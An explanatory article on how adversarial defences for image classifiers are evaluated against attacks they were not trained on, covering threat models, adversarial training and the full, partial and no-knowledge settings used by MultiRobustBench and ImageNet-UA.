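# Evaluating adversarial defences against attacks they were not trained on, and comparing defences trained on different attacks

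## Adversarial attacks, defences and the choice of test attacks

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. An adversarial defence is a way of building or training a model to withstand such changes. Researchers measure a defence by attacking the model and counting how often it still answers correctly, so the result depends on which attacks they choose. The choice is difficult because the designers of most defences attack their own model during training and adjust it to withstand the attacks they find. The test attacks may be the same as the training attacks, overlap with them, or be completely different. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in image classification, where a model (the classifier) gives each picture one label from a fixed list.

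### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs "adversarial examples". They changed photographs in ways a person can hardly see and got the classifier AlexNet to label several of them "ostrich". The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The result looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

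Small adversarial changes fool a classifier because of the direction in which they shift each input. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51% of the digits right after they added random noise that made them hardly readable. It got none right after carefully chosen changes about one-sixteenth that size. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the way a network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum moves by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With thousands of inputs, shifts too small to see can therefore change the sum a lot. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that researchers are still working out how general the weakness is.

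No defence can hold against an attacker who may do anything, since such an attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A defence therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what access to the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

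For images, the usual limit is a cap on the size of the change, called the attack strength and written ε. An image can be treated as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and the change is the altered list minus the original. For example, an image with only three numbers might have differences of 3, −4 and 0.

- The ℓ1 size adds up the differences, ignoring signs: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The ℓ2 size is ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
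- The ℓ∞ size is the largest single difference: 4.

This change is within an ℓ2 bound of ε = 5 but exceeds an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 3.

On real images, each of the three bounds permits changes that the other two rule out. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so each image is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Typical bounds in training are 8/255 (about 0.03) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1. The ℓ∞ bound lets an attacker change every number by about 0.03, which produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 bound. The ℓ2 bound lets an attacker change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ bound. The ℓ1 bound lets an attacker change seven numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,065 almost untouched.

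The last part of the threat model is the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, and can compute how each input number affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and instead queries the model or uses a substitute model, which can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Carlini and colleagues advise only on white-box tests, reasoning that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. A white-box attacker can also design an attack for the particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

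### Other ways to change a picture

ℓp bounds (the collective name for ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and their relatives) are easy to state and easy to compute with, and Carlini and colleagues nonetheless call the threat model "highly limited". Their case for using it is that a model which fails against these changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Passing is much weaker evidence, because there are many other ways to alter a picture without altering what it shows. All attacks that change the input in the same way, at any strength, form an attack family. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark that scores defences on many attacks at once, use several families besides the ℓp ones.

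Spatial attacks move pixels instead of changing their colours. StAdv searches for small displacements of each pixel that mislead the classifier, with a penalty that keeps the warp smooth. Elastic attacks instead make the warp smooth by blurring a field of displacements, whose size is capped at ε, before applying it to the image. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel greatly changes the pixel values along that edge, so a barely noticeable warp can lie far outside an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ bound.

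ReColor changes an image's colours without moving its pixels. It searches for a rule that turns each colour into a slightly different one, and penalises differences between the colour changes of neighbouring pixels.

JPEG compression represents each small patch of an image by the strengths of a set of wave patterns. JPEG attacks change those strengths under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ bound, round them as the format requires, and convert the result back to pixels.

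LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two images by comparing the internal activations they produce in a trained network such as AlexNet. It matches human judgements of similarity more closely than ℓp distances do. An LPIPS-bounded attack may change an image in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original below ε.

### Adversarial training and what it ties a defence to

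The commonest defence is adversarial training, which is a loop. Take a batch of training images and attack the model as it currently stands. Adjust the model's parameters so that it labels the attacked images correctly, then go on to the next batch and attack again. Every round needs a fresh attack, because each adjustment changes which perturbations work. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the loop as a single problem:

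$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses.

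Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack algorithm is used to approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step, changing every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within the bound after each one.

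The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. It depends on the attack as much as on the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven-step PGD at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At the same bound, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so a more thorough search alone lowered accuracy by about ten points. The attacker's access to the model made an even larger difference. Accuracy under seven-step PGD was 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy of the network, a black-box test, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy with no adversarial training.

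A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than any classifier could be. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 under FGSM alone. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

The loop also explains why a defence's robustness depends on the attacks used in training. It rewards the model only for handling changes that the inner attack produces. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST model on FGSM examples, its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained models on random noise with the same ε, and those models still got 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples wrong. The noisy images were within the same bound as the FGSM examples, but training on them gave almost no protection against FGSM.

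A defence can fail even against an attack that stays within the same bound as the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM at a large ε fitted the narrow range of examples that this one-step method produces and had no robustness to PGD. PGD training did much better. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD is robust to every gradient-based attack within the bound, and their tests supported this. Their MNIST model, trained at ε = 0.3, remained robust up to that value but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. The same model kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, a different family that it had not been trained on.

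Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well training against one family of attacks protects a model against others. Using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, they trained models against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing strength. They then tested each model on ℓ∞ and six other attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). Their score is the model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by training on that attack, taken over six attack strengths.

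| ε in ℓ∞ training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score on ℓ∞ | Mean score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to ε = 4 both scores rise, so ℓ∞ training helps against attacks outside its family. Beyond ε = 8 the scores diverge. Going from 4 to 16 adds 17 points on ℓ∞ but lowers the average on the other attacks by almost 5. Accuracy on unaltered images falls as well, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because a model trained on ℓ2 attacks had even lower accuracy on unaltered images, 68.3%, and still averaged 50.5 on the same six attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model comes to fit ℓ∞ changes and does worse on everything else. Testing only on ℓ∞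 would have shown steady improvement almost to the end of the table.

### Testing on the attack used in training

Testing only on ℓ∞ was, however, normal. A typical defence paper named a bound, trained on attacks within it and reported robust accuracy within it. A good reason for this is that, according to Carlini and colleagues, anyone trying to break a defence must stay within its stated threat model. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of size 1.5 or less, an adversarial example within some ℓ∞ bound is useful evidence about how well the system would work in practice, but it does not refute the claim. Without this rule, every defence would fail on some attack its designers never claimed to stop, and readers could not tell those failures from ones that refute the designers' claims.

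Kang and colleagues objected in August 2019, six months after that guide, that real attackers change their methods. In their example, advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads, the blockers' makers retrain them, and the advertisers alter the ads again. A test that repeats the training attacks leaves out this adaptation. They proposed testing on attacks unknown to the defence's designer, provided only that the attack leaves the picture's true label unchanged.

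The two positions are compatible. Carlini and colleagues address when a stated claim is false, while Kang and colleagues ask whether the claim was worth much to begin with. Answering the second question requires attacks that were not used in training, which makes defences harder to compare. When everyone trains and tests on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, all defences are prepared for the same test. When the test covers many families of attack, defences trained on different attacks are differently prepared for it.

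Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models on the same 180 attacks, which covered nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Some models were trained only on ℓ2 attacks, some only on ℓ∞ attacks, some on LPIPS-bounded attacks, some on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, and one only on random perturbations. None was trained on all 180 attacks. Suppose a model trained on all three ℓp families scores a few points higher than a model trained only on ℓ2 attacks. The first model may be harder to fool in general, including by attacks that nobody has invented yet, or its entire lead may come from the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, which only it was trained on. The overall scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

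## Full, partial and no knowledge of the test attacks

Telling these two explanations apart first requires a record of which test attacks the designers of each defence used. Dai and colleagues provide terms for this record. They describe a test on many attacks as a game between an attacker and a "learner" (the defender), and classify the game by comparing the attacks in the test with those the learner has information about.

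### The game

An attack enters the game as a perturbation function. Let C(x) be the set of altered images that the attacker may make from an image x, for example all images within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Given a model h, the correct label y and the loss L, the perturbation function returns the most damaging image in that set:

$$P_C(x,y,h)=\arg\max_{z\in C(x)} L(h(z),y)$$

This is the inner maximisation of adversarial training again. (The published formula evaluates the model on the unaltered image x instead of the altered image z, which must be a slip, since that loss is the same whichever z the attacker picks.)

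The set C fixes both the family and the strength of an attack, so ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 and ℓ2 changes of up to 0.51 give two different perturbation functions. The search algorithm does not change the function, because P_C is the exact maximum. Seven-step and twenty-step PGD within one bound are two approximations of the same function. In *Position*, a paper urging researchers to build defences that can be updated after release, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) call the set of allowed changes the attack space and the algorithm that searches it the attack procedure.

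A knowledge set, K_learner, is a set of perturbation functions. A defender is restricted to K_learner if the learning algorithm uses information about perturbation functions only from that set when it optimises the choice of model. This information can include more than training examples. Dai and colleagues' conference slides give queries as an example of how a learning algorithm might use it. If a team trains ten models on ℓ2 attacks, tests them all against StAdv, and releases the one that does best against StAdv, then StAdv belongs to the team's knowledge set even though no StAdv image was used in training.

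The game has three steps.

1. The environment, meaning whoever sets up the test, chooses a threshold γ, the set K of perturbation functions that can occur at test time, and the learner's knowledge set K_learner. K may be infinite, and K_learner may not have more members than K.
2. The learner chooses a learning algorithm, which produces a model h from the training data and K_learner.
3. The learner wins if the model's error on K is at most γ times the lowest error that any available model could reach on K. Otherwise the attacker wins.

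In symbols, with H for the class of available models and err_multi for an error that covers all of K, the learner wins if

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{multi}}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*\in H}\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{multi}}(h^*;K)}\le\gamma$$

If the best model in the model class gets 40% of the attacked images wrong and γ is 1.25, the learner needs an error of 50% or less. Dividing by the best possible error avoids penalising a learner for attacks that no model can withstand. For example, if an attacker can turn every image the same grey, no classifier of ten equally common classes can get below 90% error, so a model that guesses at random meets the requirement at any γ of 1 or more.

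The denominator depends on K, not K_learner. A learner with information about two of the twenty attacks therefore has to come as close to the best model as one with information about all twenty. Nobody can compute that best model for a real network, so the scores based on the game use specialist models instead, each trained directly on one test attack.

### Three relations between the sets

The learner has full knowledge if K = K_learner. This is the usual setting of adversarial training, and it also covers work on several attacks, such as training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes and testing on the same three. When K contains a single attack, the game reduces to the ordinary single-attack test.

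If the two sets differ, Dai and colleagues call this knowledge mismatch. The learner has partial knowledge if the sets share at least one attack, and no knowledge if they share none. In their example of no knowledge, the defender expects only imperceptible changes and so prepares for ℓp attacks, but the attacker uses patches, which are not in K_learner. A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only inside a small region of the image, like a sticker on a road sign.

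For image classification, Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic of the three settings. They take K to be the set of all attacks that leave a human's judgement of the image unchanged. Nobody knows how to specify the whole set, but some of its members are known, such as the ℓp attacks. Full knowledge is unrealistic because a defence should also hold against attacks that people invent later. No knowledge is unrealistic because attackers can still use the attacks already published.

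The argument is sound for a real attacker, who can use both old and new methods. But a benchmark can run only a finite selection of attacks from K, and whoever selects them decides how many the defenders already have. Kang and colleagues chose differently in the 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA, their benchmark for unforeseen attacks, where they forbid defenders to use any of the test attacks. They too justify their rule by realism, saying that defenders are unlikely to have full knowledge of the attacks their systems will meet. That is a reason not to assume full knowledge, but it doesn't rule out partial knowledge. A better reason for the rule is that it makes the whole score come from robustness that carries over from other attacks. This score gives little information about how the model fares against an attacker who also uses familiar methods, so readers who want to know that need results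 on the training attacks too.

### Choosing the error

The game does not specify how to combine a model's errors on several attacks, and different choices produce different problems. For example, a model might have 30% error under an ℓ2 attack, 40% under an ℓ∞ attack and 80% under StAdv.

The expected error weights each attack by how often the attacker uses it. With equal weights, it is 50%. If the attacker uses StAdv 10% of the time and the other two attacks equally often, it falls to 39.5%. This measure suits the few defenders who know those frequencies.

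The worst-case error is the error on the most damaging attack, here 80%, whatever the frequencies.

Dai and colleagues also allow the error on each attack to be compared separately, with its own threshold. Suppose the lowest errors that any model reaches on the three attacks are 25%, 40% and 50%. The model's errors of 30%, 40% and 80% are then 1.2, 1.0 and 1.6 times the lowest. With a threshold of 1.3 for every attack, the model loses because of StAdv. A defender willing to give up some robustness to StAdv for robustness to the other two attacks can raise the StAdv threshold to 1.7, and the model then wins. In their scores, Dai and colleagues compare a model with the best model for each attack separately. This is tougher than a comparison with one model facing all of K, because perhaps no single model can match every specialist.

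"Worst case" has a second meaning in this literature. In the 2023 game, the attacker picks one attack and uses it on every image. In the 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues, the attacker may pick a different attack for each image, and the model fails on an image if any attack in the set succeeds. If two attacks each fool a model on 30% of the images, and no image is misclassified under both, the worst-case error is 30% in the first sense and 60% in the second. The 2024 paper also defines an error for compositions, where the attacker applies several attacks in turn to the same image, such as a colour change and then a warp. It justifies the per-image and composed errors on the grounds that a real attacker would keep exploiting any weakness they found.

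How much an unknown attack raises a defender's error depends on whether the error is the average over all test attacks or the worst case. A defender with partial knowledge might know nine of ten test attacks, and have 30% error on each of the nine and 95% on the tenth. The average error is then 36.5%, not far from what full knowledge would give. The worst-case error is 95%, and preparing for the other nine attacks does not reduce it.

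### How Dai and colleagues sort defences

Dai and colleagues apply the three labels to seven published defences. Four come from work on robustness to several known attacks: AVG and MAX training, by Tramèr and Boneh; multiple steepest descent (MSD), by Maini, Wong and Kolter; and stochastic adversarial training (SAT), by Madaan, Shin and Hwang. The other three are meant to defend against attacks they were not trained on. Perceptual adversarial training, proposed by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), trains on LPIPS-bounded attacks. Variation regularisation, from an earlier paper by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, adds a penalty to adversarial training when the model gives very different outputs for two attacked versions of an image. Manifold regularisation, by Jin and Rinard, uses random changes to the images and no adversarial examples.

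| Defence | Changes used in training | Test attacks that Dai and colleagues cite | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG, MAX | every attack in a chosen set | the same set | full |
| MSD | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | the same three | full |
| SAT | one attack drawn at random from a set for each input | the same set | full |
| Perceptual adversarial training | LPIPS-bounded attacks | ℓp, ReColor, StAdv | partial |
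| Variation regularisation | ℓp or LPIPS-bounded attacks | ℓp, ReColor and StAdv attacks outside the training threat model | partial |
| Manifold regularisation | random changes | ℓ2, ℓ∞, LPIPS | none |

The four "full" labels follow directly from the definitions, but the "partial" labels do not. Dai and colleagues place perceptual adversarial training under partial knowledge because its designers tested it on attacks they had not used in training. By the formal definition, this is the reason to place it under no knowledge. If K contains only ℓp, ReColor and StAdv attacks, and K_learner contains only LPIPS-bounded ones, the two sets share no attacks. Variation regularisation raises the same difficulty whenever the score covers only attacks that were not used in its training.

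One could try to justify the label "partial knowledge" in two ways. The first is to define K as the set of all attacks that preserve the picture's meaning, and treat ℓp, ReColor and StAdv as samples from it. LPIPS-bounded attacks also belong to that set, so the overlap is not empty. Dai and colleagues probably intend this, since they say that defending against unforeseen attacks in general falls under partial knowledge. But then the label describes an ideal test that nobody can run, rather than the test that produced the published numbers. The second way is to compare the altered images themselves, because some images within an LPIPS bound also lie within an ℓ2 bound. However, the 2023 knowledge set contains perturbation functions, and two functions can return different images even where their allowed sets overlap.

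In practice, a defence belongs in the "partial" row rather than the "none" row if its training used adversarial examples. Dai and colleagues say they put manifold regularisation under no knowledge because it doesn't train on them. Laidlaw and colleagues make the distinction differently. They credit manifold regularisation with some robustness to "unseen perturbation types" and say their own method also generalises to unforeseen threat models, so they treat both methods as defences against attacks not seen in training.

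There is still a case for treating random changes differently from attacks. A learner trained on random changes within an ℓ∞ bound can learn which images are allowed, but not which of them does the most damage, and the perturbation function is defined by the most damaging one. The noise-trained MNIST models of Goodfellow and colleagues show how little knowing the allowed range alone can help. Full knowledge does not guarantee robustness either, because a defender can make poor use of the information. A defender who trains on FGSM knows the ℓ∞ perturbation function by any reasonable reading, so a test with PGD at the same bound counts as full knowledge. Yet Mądry and colleagues found that such a model can fail completely against PGD.

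### The same defence in different settings

Whether a defence has full, partial or no knowledge of the test attacks depends on the test as well as the defence. AVG, MAX, MSD and SAT have full knowledge in the experiments their designers ran, but only partial knowledge on MultiRobustBench, which adds other attack families to the three ℓp families. Dai and colleagues say that every score on their leaderboard comes from partial or no knowledge.

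ImageNet-UA shows the dependence even more clearly, because its attacks changed between versions. The earlier version consists of the six attacks, including ℓ1, that Kang and colleagues used against their ℓ∞-trained models, and they expected defenders to use ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training. The revised version has eight core attacks, none of them ℓp. It drops ℓ1 and fog, keeps the other four, and introduces four that overlay wood-grain rings, shift colours within horizontal bars, add coloured polygons, or coarsen the image into blocks. The table gives the setting for three kinds of training, comparing attacks by family and assuming that the strengths match.

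| Attacks used in training | Test on ℓ2 only | MultiRobustBench | ImageNet-UA, six attacks | ImageNet-UA, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | full | partial | none | none |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | every test attack known, and two more | partial | partial (through ℓ1) | none |
| LPIPS-bounded | none | partial | none | none |

The same ℓ2-trained model can have full knowledge of the attacks in one test and none of those in another. A model trained on all three ℓp families shares only ℓ1 attacks with ImageNet-UA, so it has no knowledge of the test attacks once the benchmark's designers drop ℓ1. A claim such as "this defence generalises to unseen attacks" is therefore incomplete unless the test is named, and the defence's level of knowledge has to be worked out again for each new test.

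The entry for three-family training on an ℓ2 test fits none of the labels well. The learner has information about every attack in the test and about other attacks too. By the wording of the definition, this is partial knowledge because the sets overlap but are unequal, even though the learner lacks no information about the test. Strictly, the game does not allow the case at all, because K_learner has three members and K has only one, which the rule in the game's opening step forbids. The 2024 paper has more sensible definitions. Full knowledge means that the defender knows every change the attacker knows, and mismatch means that the attacker knows at least one change that the defender does not, so a defender with extra knowledge still has full knowledge.

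### How much "partial" can mean

A defender has partial knowledge if they have information about at least one of the test attacks but not all of them. On a test of 180 attacks, this label covers both a defender who knows about one attack and a defender who knows about 179, though the second is practically in the full-knowledge setting. The label should therefore come with the attack coverage, which is the fraction of the test attacks that are in the defence's knowledge set. The MultiRobustBench website lists this in a column headed "% Attacks Seen".

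Counting how many test attacks a defence was trained on requires a rule for matching attack strengths. An ℓ∞ training bound of 8/255 is about 0.0314, but the benchmark tests ℓ∞ attacks at multiples of 0.005. If perturbation functions had to match exactly, a model trained at that bound would count as having no knowledge of the ℓ∞ attacks in the test. Dai and colleagues avoid this by counting every tested strength up to the one used in training. ℓ2 training at 0.5 then covers the four tested strengths 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. Training on LPIPS-bounded attacks with a bound of 1 covers all twenty LPIPS strengths in the test, which stop at 0.5. The rule is reasonable because a larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does, but it goes beyond the formal definition.

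Under this rule, training on ℓ2 attacks gives information about 4 of the 180 attacks (2.2%), training on the three ℓp families about 15 (8.3%), and training on LPIPS attacks about 20 (11.1%). All three count as partial knowledge, and each gives no information about roughly nine-tenths or more of the test attacks. These percentages don't show how varied the known attacks are. The 15 covered by ℓp training come from three families, while the 20 covered by LPIPS training come from one.

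When Dai and colleagues compute their scores, they add the unaltered image to the 180 attacks as an attack with ε = 0. Every training method uses unaltered images or small changes that include them, so every defence on the leaderboard has this attack in its knowledge set. The leaderboard therefore lists manifold regularisation as having seen 0.55% of the attacks (1 in 181). Strictly by the definition, it has partial knowledge, although the paper presents it as the only defence with none.

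If the unaltered image counts as an attack, every defence overlaps with a test that includes it, and the no-knowledge setting disappears. Comparing attacks as sets of images, as the 2024 paper does, has the same result. An ℓ2 bound of 0.5 allows a change of zero, and so does a warp or a patch, so any two attack spaces share at least the original image. That paper distinguishes only full knowledge from mismatch. "No knowledge" remains a useful category only if the comparison leaves out the unaltered image, even if the score includes accuracy on that image.

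### When the knowledge set grows

The 2023 game fixes the attacker's and defender's sets of attacks before the learner starts. In practice, people keep discovering attacks after a model is in use, and the 2024 paper lets each side's knowledge change over time through three kinds of event. A research group may publish a new attack, which adds it to both sets. An attacker may find one and keep it secret, which adds it only to the attacker's set. Or the defender's security team may find one, which adds it only to the defender's set.

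Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, define a target for defences in these terms. K(t) is the set of attacks the defender has discovered by time t, and the model's loss is measured with the attacker choosing the worst attack in K(t) for each image. This loss must stay below a limit δ_known, except during a grace period Δt after each discovery, when it may rise to a higher limit δ_unknown. If K(0) consists of the ℓp attacks the model was trained on, the model starts with full knowledge of the set. When someone publishes a spatial attack, the model has only partial knowledge of the enlarged set, and the defender must update it before the grace period ends to restore full knowledge.

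In this scheme, "full" and "partial" defences differ in how much time they spend on retraining. The defender can retrain from scratch on all known attacks after every discovery, which keeps the loss low but requires a long grace period. Or the defender can train once with a method such as perceptual adversarial training or variation regularisation and never update. This takes no time after a discovery, but the defender must accept a much higher δ_known, given how those methods score across many attacks. Dai and colleagues propose a compromise of 100 passes through the data at first and 10 more for each new attack. Unlike the 2024 version, their target measures loss only on attacks the defender has discovered, so an attack that an adversary keeps secret adds nothing to the measured loss until the defender finds out about it.

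As a defender's knowledge grows, it can also know about an attack without having a model that is robust to it. If the defender updates a model using only the newest attack, the older attacks remain in K(t), but the model may lose much of its robustness to them. When Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on ℓ2 attacks and then updated it on StAdv alone, its robustness to ℓ2 attacks dropped.

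## When an attack counts as unseen

An unseen attack is a test attack that the designers of a defence used neither to train the model nor to choose between candidate models. Evaluators still have to decide how much a test attack must differ from the training attacks to count as a different one. An attacker can search for damaging changes with a new algorithm, make larger changes than in training, or change the image in a way that training never included. Papers report all three as tests on new attacks, although the same defence may lose two points of accuracy in one case and forty-five in another.

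### A new algorithm, strength or family

Both losses come from one experiment in *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018), which puts a second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), in front of the classifier. The VAE compresses an attacked image into a short code, then uses the code to build an image as close as possible to the unattacked original. The classifier then labels the rebuilt image.

Li and Ji trained the defence on three attacks: FGSM, the single-step ℓ∞ attack; RAND-FGSM, which takes a small random step before the FGSM step; and CW, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which looks for the smallest change, measured here in ℓ2, that causes a misclassification. Because attackers will keep inventing attacks after a defence is released, Li and Ji also trained the defence on two of the attacks and tested it on the third, "untrained" one. The table gives accuracy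 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, averaged over their four classifiers.

| Test attack | Trained on all three (%) | Trained on the other two (%) | Trained on the other two and DeepFool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.1 | 83.8 | – |
| RAND-FGSM | 84.8 | 84.0 | – |
| CW | 83.6 | 38.3 | 81.7 |

FGSM and RAND-FGSM search within the same kind of ℓ∞ bound and take almost the same step, so if one is left out of training, it differs from the other in little more than the algorithm. CW is the only ℓ2 attack, and leaving it out lowers accuracy by 45 points. After Li and Ji added DeepFool, which also looks for small ℓ2 changes, to the training, leaving out CW lowered accuracy by only two points. The experiment can't show how much of the 45-point loss is due to the missing ℓ2 family and how much to the missing algorithm, because DeepFool and CW also search in similar ways. It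 does show that an "untrained attack" can be an easy test or a very hard one.

The game that Dai and colleagues define does not depend on the search algorithm, but changing the algorithm can alter the result a great deal. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with Fast-LPA, a quick search for damaging changes within an LPIPS bound. They then tested it with two slower searches at an LPIPS bound of 0.5. The model classified 26.6% of the images correctly under perceptual PGD and 9.8% under the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA). Both algorithms search the same set of images, so the 17-point gap shows that perceptual PGD missed many damaging images that LPA found, not that the model is less robust to a new kind of change. The 9.8% figure is therefore the better estimate of the model's robustness within that bound.

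Dai and colleagues argue that a model trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 should do hardly any worse when the attack strength rises to 0.51. A good defence should meet this requirement, but training doesn't guarantee it. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just beyond its training bound. Lowering the bound is safer because it only removes options from the attacker.

An attack's strength also matters when its family is new to the model. Kang and colleagues tested an ℓ2-trained ImageNet-100 model on elastic attacks, which warp the image. The model seemed to defend well at small strengths, and only larger strengths showed that its ℓ2 robustness did not carry over. A designer who tests an unfamiliar family at a single low strength can easily overestimate the defence's robustness.

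Most people use "unseen attack" to mean an attack from a family the defence was not trained on. This is also the hardest case to define, because the boundaries between families are conventions and the sets of images that different families allow can overlap.

### Counting the attacks a defence has seen

The "% Attacks Seen" column of MultiRobustBench combines attack strength and family in a single number and does not account for the attack algorithm. Counting the unaltered image alongside the 180 attacks makes the shares slightly higher than they would be for the attacks alone. The table lists shares reconstructed by arithmetic, which match the four percentages that Dai and colleagues print.

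| Changes used in training | Tested strengths within the training bound | With the unaltered image | Share of 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random changes (manifold regularisation) | 0 | 1 | 0.55% |
| ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.76% |
| ℓ1 up to 2000/255, ℓ2 up to 128/255, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 5 + 4 + 6 = 15 | 16 | 8.84% |
| LPIPS up to 1 | 20 | 21 | 11.60% |

In the row for the three ℓp families, the ℓ1 training bound is about 7.84 and the tested strengths go up in steps of 1.5, so five of them fall within the bound. The ℓ∞ bound is about 0.031 and the steps are 0.005, so six fall within it.

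The percentages depend heavily on the largest attack strength tested. The LPIPS tests stop at half the training bound, whereas the ℓ2 tests go up to 2.5, five times the training bound. If the ℓ2 tests had also used twenty strengths but stopped at 0.5, the same ℓ2-trained model would also have had a share of 11.60%.

Counting more of the tested attacks as seen does not mean that the model withstands them. Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks at a strength of 0.7 to the training of a model that already used LPIPS attacks. Under their counting rule, 14 more of the tested attacks then count as seen, which raises the share from 11.6% to 19.3%. But they tracked the model's worst-case scores for each attack type during training, and these looked much the same with and without the elastic attacks.

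### Overlap between families

The column treats a family that was absent from training as entirely unknown, which is not always right. The weakest ℓ∞ test attack changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.005, so the ℓ2 size of the change is at most 0.005 × √3072, or about 0.28. This is within the ℓ2 bound of 0.5. If training at a large ℓ2 bound counts as information about smaller ℓ2 bounds, it should also count as information about this ℓ∞ attack. Six attacks, or 3.31%, would then count as seen for the ℓ2-trained model. At the next tested strength, 0.010, the ℓ2 size can reach 0.55, so some of the images fall outside the bound.

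The overlap is probably much larger for LPIPS, by design. The designers of perceptual adversarial training wanted to train on every change that people can't notice, and used LPIPS distance as a stand-in for what people notice. They say that ℓp and spatial attacks fall almost entirely within the set of unnoticeable changes, but that patch attacks may not.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. First, they attacked the same ImageNet-100 pictures with ℓ2 attacks, StAdv (a spatial attack) and LPA. Nearly all the pictures vulnerable to ℓ2 or StAdv were also vulnerable to LPA, while those vulnerable to ℓ2 and to StAdv overlapped only in part. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a strong attack could succeed on all the same pictures by changing them in quite different ways. Second, and more directly, they measured how far examples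 from five kinds of attack (ℓ2, ℓ∞, JPEG, StAdv and ReColor) were from their originals. The ℓp distances varied enormously from one kind of attack to another, but the LPIPS distances were similar, so one moderate LPIPS bound can include many examples of all five.

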